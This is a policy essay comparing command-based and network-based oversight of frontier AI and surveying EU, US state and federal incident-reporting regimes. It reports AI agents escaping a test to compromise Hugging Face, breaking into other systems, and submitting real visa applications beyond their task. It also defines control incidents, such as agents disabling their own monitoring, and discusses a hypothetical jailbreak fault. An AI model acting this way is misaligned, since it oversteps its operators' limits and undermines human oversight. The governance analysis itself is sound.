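# Combining hierarchical accountability with networked information sharing in frontier AI oversight

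## What hierarchy, networks and accountability mean in AI oversight

Frontier AI usually refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The companies that build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers. Oversight of frontier AI means the efforts of governments and other outside bodies to find out what these models can do, get dangerous faults repaired and hold developers accountable for their conduct. It requires the authority to demand explanations from companies and penalise them. It also requires information, most of which the companies hold. These two requirements can conflict, since a company that expects a fine for what it admits has a reason to admit less. Oversight systems therefore tend to combine commands with voluntary information sharing, and people disagree about how much to rely on each.

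### Who holds the information

A regulator of frontier AI can test a released model by questioning it as any customer would, much as an environmental inspector can sample the river below a factory without the factory's permission. But this reveals little about the model's training run, the results of the developer's own safety tests, the safeguards that failed during development, or the stronger model the developer plans to release next. Developers learn these things first, and sometimes nobody else learns them.

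*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists the information that outside bodies would need from developers. Some of it covers how a developer builds and deploys a model: its architecture, computing power, training data, and current and planned uses. Some covers risks and harms, including test results, dangerous capabilities such as skill at cyberattacks, and incidents. Incidents include near misses, which are events that caused no reportable harm but could foreseeably have done so. The rest covers mitigations, from technical safeguards to staff screening, and cases where they failed.

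Governments at the time had little of this information. Kolt and colleagues judged that regulators were often caught off guard, and pointed out that early drafts of the European Union's AI Act did not cover foundation models (large models that serve as the base for many products). Aviation regulators, by contrast, may inspect new aircraft technology thoroughly, and financial regulators get privileged access to new products. Public records of AI failures did not provide the missing information either. The AI Incident Database held more than 2,000 reports, but they covered tangible harms from systems already in use and left out vulnerabilities and near misses. Newer reporting laws change who must tell whom, but the developer still gets the information first.

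Besides the developers, four kinds of organization are involved in frontier AI oversight. Regulators, such as the European Commission's AI Office, have legal powers. Government testing institutes examine models, sometimes before release; the UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) got early access to models through developers' voluntary commitments. Private evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, run their own tests, usually with the developer's agreement. Industry forums, such as the Frontier Model Forum, let rival developers exchange safety findings.

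None of these is an obvious recipient for every report. Kolt and colleagues wanted a government recipient to be able to keep secrets, understand what it reads, have the legal authority and resources to respond, and be independent enough to do so impartially. They thought governments would still have to develop this combination, and that cyber and biosecurity reports might belong with different agencies. They also proposed sending details of model development only to governments, and reports on risks and mitigations to other developers and independent experts as well. This would keep commercial secrets from competitors, and some of the team worked at Google DeepMind, which could benefit from that. They acknowledge that the two kinds of information are hard to separate, because a new technique for making a model behave as intended is both a safety measure and part of the product.

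### Command and exchange

In a hierarchy, one body has the authority to give orders to another, demand information from it and penalise it. A tax office has this authority over taxpayers, and a regulator with statutory powers has it over developers. In a network, bodies that cannot command one another exchange information because they expect to benefit.

Writing on economic organization had long focused on two forms, the market and the hierarchy. Walter Powell's *Neither Market nor Hierarchy* (1990) added the network as a distinct form based on reciprocal communication and exchange. Powell drew his examples from craft trades, high-technology industries, regional economies and fields where single firms had once done everything in-house.

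Markets, hierarchies and networks differ in how one party gets something from another. In a market it pays, and the two may never meet again. In a hierarchy it gives an order. In a network it asks, and it expects to return the favour at some point, with nobody keeping exact accounts. AI oversight contains all three. A developer that hires an evaluator for a fee is buying a service, a regulator that requires a report is giving an order, and a testing institute that swaps results with two developers belongs to a network. Powell's account of networks should be applied to AI oversight with caution, because he was writing about organisations that produce things together and have a common interest in the product, while a developer and a testing institute may not want the same thing.

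The power to command is a safer way to distinguish hierarchies from networks than trust is. Trust is often named as the mark of a network, but Ronfeldt (2016), in *Organizational forms compared*, a survey of scholars' tables comparing organizational forms, argues that every form relies on trust of some kind. This holds in AI oversight, where a developer that gives a regulator a full account of a weakness is trusting the regulator not to let it leak to an attacker, whatever the regulator's legal powers.

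In a hierarchy, a regulator with the right powers can make an unwilling firm open its files, suspend a product or pay a fine. A hierarchy also has someone at the top, so outsiders know whom to question. Its weakness is that the people with authority to decide are usually several levels removed from those who understand the fault. The account gets shorter at each level, and officials can only demand what they know to ask for. *Market, Hierarchy, and Trust*, a 2001 paper on the knowledge economy, treats price, authority and trust as three ways to coordinate work, and rates authority below trust where the work depends on knowledge.

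Information moves faster and spreads more widely through a network than through a hierarchy. A specialist can tell ten others in an afternoon, in their own vocabulary, and each can add something. Ronfeldt notes that Powell, too, thought networks might be especially good at gathering and processing information. But nobody in a network can force members to share what they know or act on what they learn, and some may receive warnings without giving any. Kolt and colleagues address this last problem with a reciprocity rule, under which only developers that contribute reports receive them. The rule gives firms a reason to join, but it also withholds warnings from careless developers outside the scheme, who may need them most.

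Such an exchange depends on trust, and *Market, Hierarchy, and Trust* favors "reflective" trust over the blind, traditional kind. In AI oversight, that would presumably mean taking a developer's report in good faith while keeping some way to check it.

### What counts as accountability

Under some definitions of accountability, a developer can obey orders and share reports without being accountable to anyone. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), complained that the word had become a dustbin for good intentions, and gave it a narrow definition that has since been very influential in European writing on public administration. He defines accountability as a three-step relationship between an actor and a forum. The forum is whoever the actor answers to, such as a superior, a court, a parliament, an audit office or even a journalist.

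1. **Information.** The actor is obliged to tell the forum about its conduct, and to explain and justify it.
2. **Discussion.** The forum can question the actor, both on the facts and on whether the conduct was legitimate.
3. **Consequences.** The forum passes judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

The word "may" in the last step matters because Bovens requires only that a sanction be possible, not that anyone impose it. He thinks this possibility separates being held to account from handing over information without commitment, though some scholars think reporting and debate are enough for accountability. Bovens counts fines, vetoes, forced resignations and bad publicity as sanctions. The forum need not impose the sanction itself. For example, an audit office can expose waste and leave it to parliament to put pressure on the minister.

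That allowance matters for AI, where testing institutes can seldom punish anyone. If a regulator or legislature stands ready to act on an institute's findings, the institute can still be part of an accountability relationship. Otherwise, the developer has only a duty of answerability to the institute, meaning it must explain and justify its conduct to a listener who cannot impose consequences. Papadopoulos (2023), in *Understanding Accountability in Democratic Governance*, likewise uses "answerability" for the giving of reasons and "enforceability" for the consequences. He warns that a full and frank account may lead to no real debate and no penalty. Parliaments with large formal powers can be ineffective in practice. Voters can punish a government but often know little, and they depend on the press, which knows more but has no formal power to punish. AI oversight is similarly split between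 well-informed institutes and powerful but badly informed legislatures.

Transparency also differs from accountability. A developer that publishes a system card, a document on a model's abilities and test results, has been transparent, but nobody in particular has the task of questioning the developer. Bovens regards transparency as a precondition of accountability, since forums need information to work with, but not as a form of it.

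A command does not always produce accountability either. A regulator that orders a developer to delay a release is exercising control in advance, and it can do so without hearing the developer's explanation. Accountability in Bovens's sense concerns what an actor has already done, although actors who expect tough questioning will often adjust their conduct beforehand. A network can also hold its members to account in a limited way. Rival developers can question a member and exclude it from the information exchange if they dislike its answers.

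Both scholars were writing about public power, and Papadopoulos expressly excludes influential actors who have no mandate to make binding decisions. The three steps fit a private AI developer well enough, but its duty to account has a different basis, because voters did not delegate power to it.

### A dangerous fault, reported two ways

Suppose a developer, Halden, sells a model that thousands of firms use. A Halden engineer finds that a series of innocent-looking requests makes the model drop its safeguards and write working attacks on the software that runs water plants. Three rivals trained their models using similar methods.

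The report goes up the chain of command from the engineer, who on Monday is the only person who knows about the fault. She can write it up but cannot withdraw the model, and she is to blame if she keeps quiet. She tells the head of safety, who can recommend a shutdown and will have to explain any delay in passing the news on. On Wednesday the report reaches the chief executive, who can switch the feature off that day and can no longer claim ignorance. On Friday Halden sends the regulator the four-page notice required by law. An official there now knows that the fault exists, though he could not reproduce it. He can order Halden to suspend the model, and if nobody acts on the notice for a week, the regulator is to blame for the delay. His superior briefs the minister, who understands perhaps a paragraph of the notice, can press the regulator to move faster, and has to answer in parliament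 if things go wrong.

A named person is responsible for the decision at every step. In Bovens's description, each middle manager holds those below to account and answers to those above, and the person at the top answers to the outside world for everyone. Meanwhile, the three rivals have not heard about the fault, so they cannot repair it and nobody could fairly blame them for that.

Suppose the engineer instead posts her finding on a confidential channel run by an industry forum. By Monday evening, the safety teams at all four developers know about it, as does a participating government testing institute. Each developer can repair only its own model, and so far only Halden has anything to answer for. On Tuesday, the institute reproduces the attack and finds the same weakness in two of the rival models. It can only advise those companies, and it could be at fault only for bad advice. One of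 them repairs its model on Wednesday. The other, ten days from a launch, judges the risk small and does nothing. It alone has the power to fix its model, and it would be the natural target of blame if outsiders knew. The institute then passes its findings to a sister institute abroad, which now knows as much as anyone but has no power over any of the companies and owes an explanation only to its own government. By Friday, some sixty people understand the fault better than the regulator's official ever would, but none of them has told the regulator.

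If an attacker later uses the unrepaired model to shut down a water plant, the company that waited is the obvious culprit. But it disobeyed no instruction, because nobody had the authority to give one. The other developers had shared what they knew and assumed the institute would handle the rest. The institute had given its advice. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, in which outsiders can hardly work out who contributed what to a bad result. He lists four ways to deal with it: hold the organisation liable as a body, make its head answer for everyone, make any member answer for all, or judge each person by their own part. An informal exchange has no head and often no legal existence, so the first two can be applied only to its members individually. Making any member answer for all would punish the company that did the repair along with the one that did not. Judging each member by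 its own part is fairest, but it requires outsiders to see the messages.

Both stories could end differently. A regulator with good engineers might warn the rivals within the hour, and the forum might expel the company that failed to act. How often either happens is an empirical question.

### The question of precedence

Halden's engineer could have used both channels. A hybrid regime is an oversight system that has both, with rules that link them. The laws and agreements now in force are mostly of this kind. The disagreement is over which channel should lead. If command leads, the exchange exists to inform those who can give orders, and a firm must assume that anything it tells a peer may reach an official. If exchange leads, punishment is secondary, and a regulator may be told things that it has agreed not to use. The political economist Grahame Thompson, whom Ronfeldt quotes, held that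 no network can work effectively unless the state continues to play a leading role around it. That view leaves open how often the state should step in.

The company that runs the water plant appears in neither channel until the attack. It belongs to the outside publics, who are affected by oversight decisions but take no part in the exchange. They include citizens, legislatures, courts, harmed third parties, independent researchers and the press. Papadopoulos gives two grounds on which such people can claim an account. They may have delegated the power, as voters do to a government, and can then reach the minister and the regulator through parliament. Or the outcome may affect them, as it does the plant and its customers. People who rely on the second ground have to show that a decision left them worse off, but the evidence may be in messages they are not allowed to read, a problem that critics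 of confidential networks emphasize. Anyone combining hierarchy and networks has to decide which one leads, and which outsiders will then lack the means to judge how well the arrangement worked.

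## How current regimes combine orders with exchange

A company that sells a frontier model in Europe and the United States now deals with a regulator in Brussels, an emergency-services office in Sacramento, a White House task force and several testing institutes. Some of these bodies can get the company fined for withholding information, while others rely on it to share information voluntarily. New York and Illinois will add their own duties in January 2027.

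*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes incident reporting from information sharing. Incident reporting is formal notice to a designated government body of a qualifying event. Information sharing is a continuing, multidirectional exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. Most regimes have some of each, but few have rules for moving a report from one channel into the other.

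### The European Union

The EU has the strongest powers to give orders. Its AI Act puts the heaviest duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk". By default, this includes any model whose training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Under the central duty, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, these companies must "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" what they know about serious incidents and possible remedies. They report to the European Commission's AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities.

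According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024), an incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition excludes near misses.

Article 55 sets no reporting deadline in days, but a voluntary code that independent experts wrote to help companies comply does. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for the remaining harms. After the first report, a signatory must send an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60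 days after that, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The reports must cover the chain of events, the model's role, the people affected, the corrective steps and the root cause. Signatories must also check the press, research papers and incident databases for incidents they have missed, and give users and other outsiders a way to report incidents.

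The reporting deadlines in the EU's Code of Practice bind only the companies that signed it. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's summary, wrongly attributes them to the Act itself, which would make them binding on every provider. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Code, while Meta declined in 2025. A company that hasn't signed must still report without undue delay, but it can argue about how much time that allows. Signing doesn't guarantee safety from enforcement, because adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* points out.

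Once the AI Office has a report, the Commission can demand documents and further information under Article 91. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92, with access through the model's interface or even to its source code. Under Article 93, the Commission can then request that the company reduce a risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the market. A company that refuses any of this, or that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

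Two other bodies work with the AI Office, and neither can punish anyone. The AI Board has one representative from each member state. The AI Office must consult the Board before evaluating a model and tell it about any measures the Office takes, so national governments learn of a case even where they have no power over the company. The scientific panel consists of 60 independent experts. It can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, and it can ask the Commission to demand information the panel needs for its work. Unlike testing institutes elsewhere, the panel has a formal way to bring a suspicion to an official who can act on it, though the official may decide not to.

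The Act also regulates onward sharing, in which the authority that received a report passes it to another authority, firm or institute. If a national authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk product because it lacks information about the model inside, it can ask the AI Office, which must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days. The Commission may exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU only if the two sides have an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. The Act does not require anyone to warn other developers.

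These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties, and models already on the market when the duties began have longer to comply. In late August the Commission sent requests for information to the main AI companies, including Chinese ones. According to Arab 48's Arabic-language news report *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies by October, and such requests do not establish that anyone broke the law.

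In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) and Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* described an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had broken into other organisations' systems. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* more cautiously noted that the European Commission had only asked for information, had found no breach and had imposed no sanction. It added that it was not publicly known whether the letters were simple requests or formal decisions.

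Later events fit the more careful account. On 6 November the AI Office sent both companies further questions. According to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, it asked how many incidents there had been, which of them occurred in Europe, which models caused them, and how the companies had changed their practices since. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, told Portuguese journalists a few days later that she did not yet have a complete picture. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that requests for information always come first and that investigations are also possible. The Commission was therefore still at the first stage of enforcement in early November.

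The Act's uncertain reach may be one reason for caution. It generally excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and several of the year's incidents began in tests. Punto Informatico quotes a Commission official as saying that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Some lawyers disagree, and Punto Informatico notes that the Commission's broad reading could lead to its first legal clashes with the companies.

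Sources also disagree about how much harm makes an incident reportable. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped an internal cybersecurity test and compromised part of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, doubt that OpenAI had to report this, because nobody died, no critical infrastructure stopped working and no property was seriously damaged. They link in support to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, a legal analysis in which Herbosch (2026) concludes that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The Commission's non-binding guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. OpenAI notified the AI Office anyway, so no court has had to decide whether it was obliged to.

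The Commission does not treat a company's report as an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, which compares this to how European regulators handle data breach notices. This protection is weaker than a safe harbour, a rule that reduces or removes penalties for those who report promptly and truthfully. The AI Office can still use what it learns from the report.

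### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first American state law of this type. It requires a frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must report it within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency.

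Four kinds of event qualify:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm. The statute reserves "catastrophic" for dangers on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
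- A model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the last can occur without anyone being harmed. Fischer and Presta call the definition narrow and write that no escape by an AI agent has yet clearly met it. California officials took the same view of the Hugging Face attack, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a study of the gaps in these laws by the think tank GovAI.

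The report can be short. It needs the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and a statement of whether the developer was using the model internally at the time. It does not need a root-cause analysis like the Code's. Large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) must also send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use in-house. This provision is unusual because it covers models that no customer has seen.

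California divides between two offices the roles that the EU combines. The Office of Emergency Services receives reports, but the law gives it no power to inspect a developer or order a model off the market. The Attorney General can sue a large developer that fails to report or that breaks its own published safety framework, for up to $1 million per violation. Bovens's three steps are therefore spread over two offices, and the arrangement works only if the Office of Emergency Services shares what it learns with the Attorney General, which the statute permits but does not require. Either office may also pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after weighing the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. Other developers and foreign regulators are not among the listed recipients, and the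 reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

SB 53 also allows developers to comply with a federal reporting standard in place of the state's. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document for this purpose if its reporting standards are equivalent or stricter. The federal standard need not require any report to California. If the state uses this provision, developers will avoid some duplicate paperwork, but the state regulator may not hear about incidents in California.

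New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and defines an incident in essentially the same way. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state has opened a portal where developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must register by that date. The new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust (DIGIT) will carry out the law. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The governor also launched a research centre at Binghamton University, which will evaluate models independently and help DIGIT review the companies' safety frameworks. New York's office therefore starts with technical advisers, unlike California's.

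Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day and sets the same 72-hour deadline. It adds independent audits, which start in 2028 according to Tam's *United States*, a law firm's overview from late November. Connecticut has a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers.

Suppose that on a Monday morning in February 2027 a developer discovers a serious cyberattack by its own model that qualifies for reporting under every regime. The developer must report it to New York and Illinois by Thursday, to Brussels by Saturday if it signed the Code, and to California by the Tuesday two weeks later. It will probably send the report to all four on Thursday, since it gains little by holding back a report it has already written. These deadlines apply only to incidents that qualify.

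### Washington

No federal law clearly requires a developer to report that its model has escaped. The existing federal measures are agreements, statements and guidance, most of them from the autumn of 2026.

Testing is the oldest part. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a unit of NIST, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. It planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies. The government has since renamed the unit twice, first as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and then, after President Trump told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The unit also convenes the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce,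 which brings in specialists from defense, energy, homeland security and health agencies. A CAISSI tester who finds that a model can help with a biological weapon can therefore consult specialists in such weapons. Neither CAISSI nor the taskforce can fine a developer or delay a release.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is also voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can sue over it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed it in late September 2026 and committed to what Fischer and Presta describe as four layers of controls and audits.

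On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Five days later, the Force issued a statement to Axios after Anthropic told the State Department that a model in testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website. The statement said companies must disclose and remedy incidents involving their models as a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, according to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. It specified no penalty or means of enforcement. The Force's leaders also warned companies that "delayed notification" would not be tolerated, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

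It is hard to say what kind of obligation this is. The Force adopted its charter on 15 October and, according to the White House, discussed no new laws or rules at that meeting. Two days later Clayton said on television that the public wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat", yet MeriTalk, which covers federal technology, reported that the task force was still considering mandatory reporting requirements, which implies that none yet bound companies. Clayton also said that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website. That is difficult to enforce under existing law because the main federal hacking statute requires proof of intentional access, as Fischer and Presta note, and it is unclear whose intention that would be when an agent acts by itself.

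Companies may comply anyway. Political scientists use the phrase "shadow of hierarchy" for the influence that a credible threat of state command has on nominally voluntary cooperation. A developer that sells to the federal government has reasons to stay on good terms with its director of national intelligence. The Force has 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to make recommendations. Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary and one of its vice chairs, is to design a system through which developers give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (prompts that make a model drop its safeguards). Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Trump said the Force would also consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations and infrastructure companies. Consultation on policy would not give any of these groups access to a report.

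The most detailed federal document has the least force. On 16 October NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test agents on long tasks with little supervision. Frances Green, a lawyer who summarized them in the National Law Review, thinks the main new element is two definitions. An "SI control incident" occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator uses to limit the task or keep humans in charge. An "SI control near-miss" is an event that did not become an incident but posed a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

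"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary told the agent to do it. If an attacker hides commands in a web page and the agent obeys them, the agencies treat its actions as instructed and the attack as a conventional security problem. A control incident, in which the AI system is the source, can also be a cyber incident, in which a computer system is the target. Hoefer (2026) adds in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that an event counts as a control incident whether or not it affects anyone outside the company.

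That makes the federal threshold far lower than the statutory ones. An agent that switches off its own monitoring for an hour but causes no damage could be a full control incident in the NIST sense, while under the AI Act or most of SB 53 it would be at most a near miss. A NIST near miss is a step further from harm. For example, an agent might find an unsecured route out of its test environment and not use it. If companies reported such events, the government would learn about weak controls before they caused harm, but it would also have a large volume of reports to handle.

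The practices call for broader information sharing than any other American government document on the subject. A developer should notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised, including those it used only to reach other targets, and give their security teams timelines and transcripts. It should share lessons with the evaluators and infrastructure companies it works with. It should meet its legal duties to CISA and law enforcement first, then voluntarily report incidents and near misses to CAISSI and to the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center, and explain why the agent acted as it did. It should preserve tamper-resistant logs, intermediate versions of the model and records of the actions its controls blocked, so that it can give that explanation. Green expects these voluntary practices to become a benchmark for what courts consider reasonable, and the new definitions to appear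 in contracts and insurance questionnaires. If she is right, judges and insurers will exercise some of the authority over developers that the agencies lack.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, but the pending bills on AI oversight have not become law. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking one of them, the FRONTIER Act, to expand incident reporting and override only those state laws that are less strict. Tam's overview lists several other bipartisan bills, with provisions for independent audits, testing before release and the power to shut dangerous systems down. More than two dozen House members also formed a caucus that plans to investigate the causes of AI incidents as they happen and inform Congress, using members' contacts in industry and the intelligence services. The caucus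 is an information network inside a legislature, and it depends on what those contacts choose to share. The Justice Department also created a task force on 5 November, but Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* describes its targets as foreign states, criminals and fraudsters who tamper with American AI, not developers who withhold information.

### Institutes abroad and companies among themselves

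Britain's AI Security Institute, like CAISI, tests frontier models under voluntary agreements. It cannot compel a developer to hand over a model or block a release because of its findings. However, companies take its technical staff seriously, and it can compare results with partners. In an April 2024 memorandum, the British and American institutes agreed to share information and test models together. Later that year they jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Britain has a separate memorandum with Australia. Such memoranda do not normally create legally enforceable duties, so a partner that withholds a finding mainly risks its reputation.

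A wider network of institutes began in November 2024 with ten members, including Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore, Kenya and the European Commission. It mostly works on methods. Members run the same tests on the same model and find out why their results differ, which would help a regulator in one country rely on a test from another. The Commission's position is unusual because it can fine the companies whose models the other members test by consent. An institute that depends on voluntary access might therefore hesitate to tell the Commission about a fault. The Act's confidentiality rules also limit what the Commission can share in return.

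Companies exchange information through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members in March 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. That month the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share three types of information: vulnerabilities and ways around safeguards, threats from people who misuse the models, and capabilities that could endanger the public. NIST gave the scheme its own slot at the May 2026 workshop. But because the Forum is a trade body, it cannot order a member to repair a model, and its own members would have to vote for any penalty.

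### Two faults under the current rules

In the first version of the Halden story, the fictional developer sent its regulator a legally required notice of a fault that let its model write working attacks on water plants. No law in force in December 2026 would clearly have required that notice. Nobody had used the fault yet, so it had disrupted no infrastructure and injured no one, and neither the AI Act nor SB 53 would have made Halden report it. The fault is also not a control incident, since the model does what a user tells it to. A signatory of the EU Code might have had to update the safety report that it files before a model goes on sale. The Super Intelligence Force wants reports of jailbreaks, but its reporting system is still being planned. The Frontier Model Forum does cover this kind of fault, so at present Halden would share it through exchange, if at all.

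Anthropic's visa applications are nearly the reverse. The company had told its model to fill in a practice copy of a government form, and when the copy failed to load, the model found the real form online and submitted it. Hoefer thinks this looks like a control incident. Because it harmed nobody, California's definition would cover it only under the deception clause, which fits badly. The department that received the forms would learn of the episode through the voluntary practices or the Force's demand. Other developers could not count on learning how the practice environment failed unless Anthropic told them or published the details, as it did.

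In both cases the information exists, but no rule requires it to be passed on. The Forum's members have no general duty to share a warning with a regulator. A regulator in Brussels or Sacramento has no duty to warn a reporting company's rivals, whose models may have the same fault. CAISI can test a model but has no federal regulator to send a bad result to. California may forward a report to Washington but has no assurance of receiving information in return. The table shows the current state of each arrangement.

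| Regime | Strength of command | Breadth of exchange | Missing link |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | High: demands for information, evaluation, withdrawal, fines of up to 3% of turnover | Medium: AI Board, scientific panel, national authorities | To other developers, and to foreign regulators without a confidentiality arrangement |
| California SB 53 | Medium: duty to report in 15 days or 24 hours, up to $1 million per violation, no power of recall | Low to medium: may forward to legislature, governor, federal government and state agencies | From the office that receives reports to the Attorney General, as a duty; to other developers |
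| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Medium: 72 hours, up to $1 million, then $3 million | Untested: DIGIT will work with a university research centre | To California and Brussels, which may receive the same report on other dates |
| CAISSI agreements and TRAINS Taskforce | Low: access by consent | Medium: federal specialists, developers, the British institute | To a federal body that could act on a bad result |
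| White House Accord and Super Intelligence Force | Uncertain: "mandatory" notice without a stated penalty | Low so far: reporting system still in design | From the Force's demand to any statute |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | None directly; perhaps later through courts and insurers | High on paper: victims, evaluators, suppliers, government | From voluntary near-miss reports to the state regulators |
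| UK institute, memoranda and international network | Low: access by consent | Medium to high among institutes | From a shared finding to a regulator with authority over the developer |
| Frontier Model Forum | None from the state | High among members, closed to others | To regulators, and to developers outside the Forum |

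## The view that command should lead and exchange should serve it

Under the rules in force at the end of 2026, the fictional developer Halden would tell its rivals about its water-plant fault only if it chose to. People who want command to lead think a regulator should instead demand the facts first, then use voluntary channels to fill any gaps.

Supporters of this view argue that a purely voluntary exchange will tend to fill up with information that is easy to share. A developer that shares a new test method gives up little and may earn some goodwill. If it admits that its best-selling model helps people attack water plants, it could lose customers and have to delay a launch, while most of the benefit goes to others. Careful developers will probably contribute more than careless ones, so outsiders will learn least about the companies that worry them most. Regulators may not even notice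 the gap, because from outside they can't tell whether a month without reports was a month without faults. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear how members of the Frontier Model Forum implement and use their information-sharing agreement.

### Negotiating under a threat

People who hold this view think companies negotiate and share information more usefully when someone with authority is in the background. Few of them want officials to run everything by order. Part of the theory comes from the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf, who observed in *Games Real Actors Could Play* (1994) that people coordinate more than markets, communities and hierarchies can explain. He argued that they do so by negotiating inside an existing structure. The structure makes it easier to find deals that leave everyone better off, which he called positive coordination. It also discourages deals that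 harm others, and he called avoiding such deals negative coordination.

For Scharpf, though, the structure could be either a hierarchical organisation or a network of lasting relationships, so his argument doesn't settle which should lead. The case for command rests more on research into the shadow of hierarchy. Héritier and Lehmkuhl (2008) asked in *The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance* whether industry-level arrangements work by themselves or need the threat of state action. They treat the government as a principal that leaves a task to an agent, such as a trade association, which knows more about the task and may want something different. Legislators can threaten the agent with a harsher law, and companies' responses depend on how likely they think the law is and what they expect it to contain.

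The paper and plastics industries provide the most direct test. Héritier and Eckert, in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (2008), found that plastics companies were willing to regulate themselves because they feared a new law, and paper companies because they feared a stricter one. But the European Commission did not closely monitor either industry afterwards or penalise failures. Self-regulation in plastics worked poorly as a result, while in paper strong market incentives made up for the missing supervision. A threat may therefore get companies to sign an agreement without getting them to carry it out, which is a reason to watch what the six signatories of the White House Accord do once political attention moves elsewhere.

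Héritier and Lehmkuhl also describe a forum in Florence where energy regulators and companies met. It produced workable technical guidelines but was less successful when participants had to decide who would bear a cost. The Commission maintained the threat of legislation to break deadlocks. AI developers might likewise find it easier to agree on how to test a model than on who should postpone a launch.

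Not every case supports the theory. In European competition policy, Lehmkuhl credited better results to the Commission's manoeuvring against the national governments that tried to restrain it, rather than to the shadow of hierarchy. The evidence also comes from only a handful of European case studies, none of them about companies reporting their own faults.

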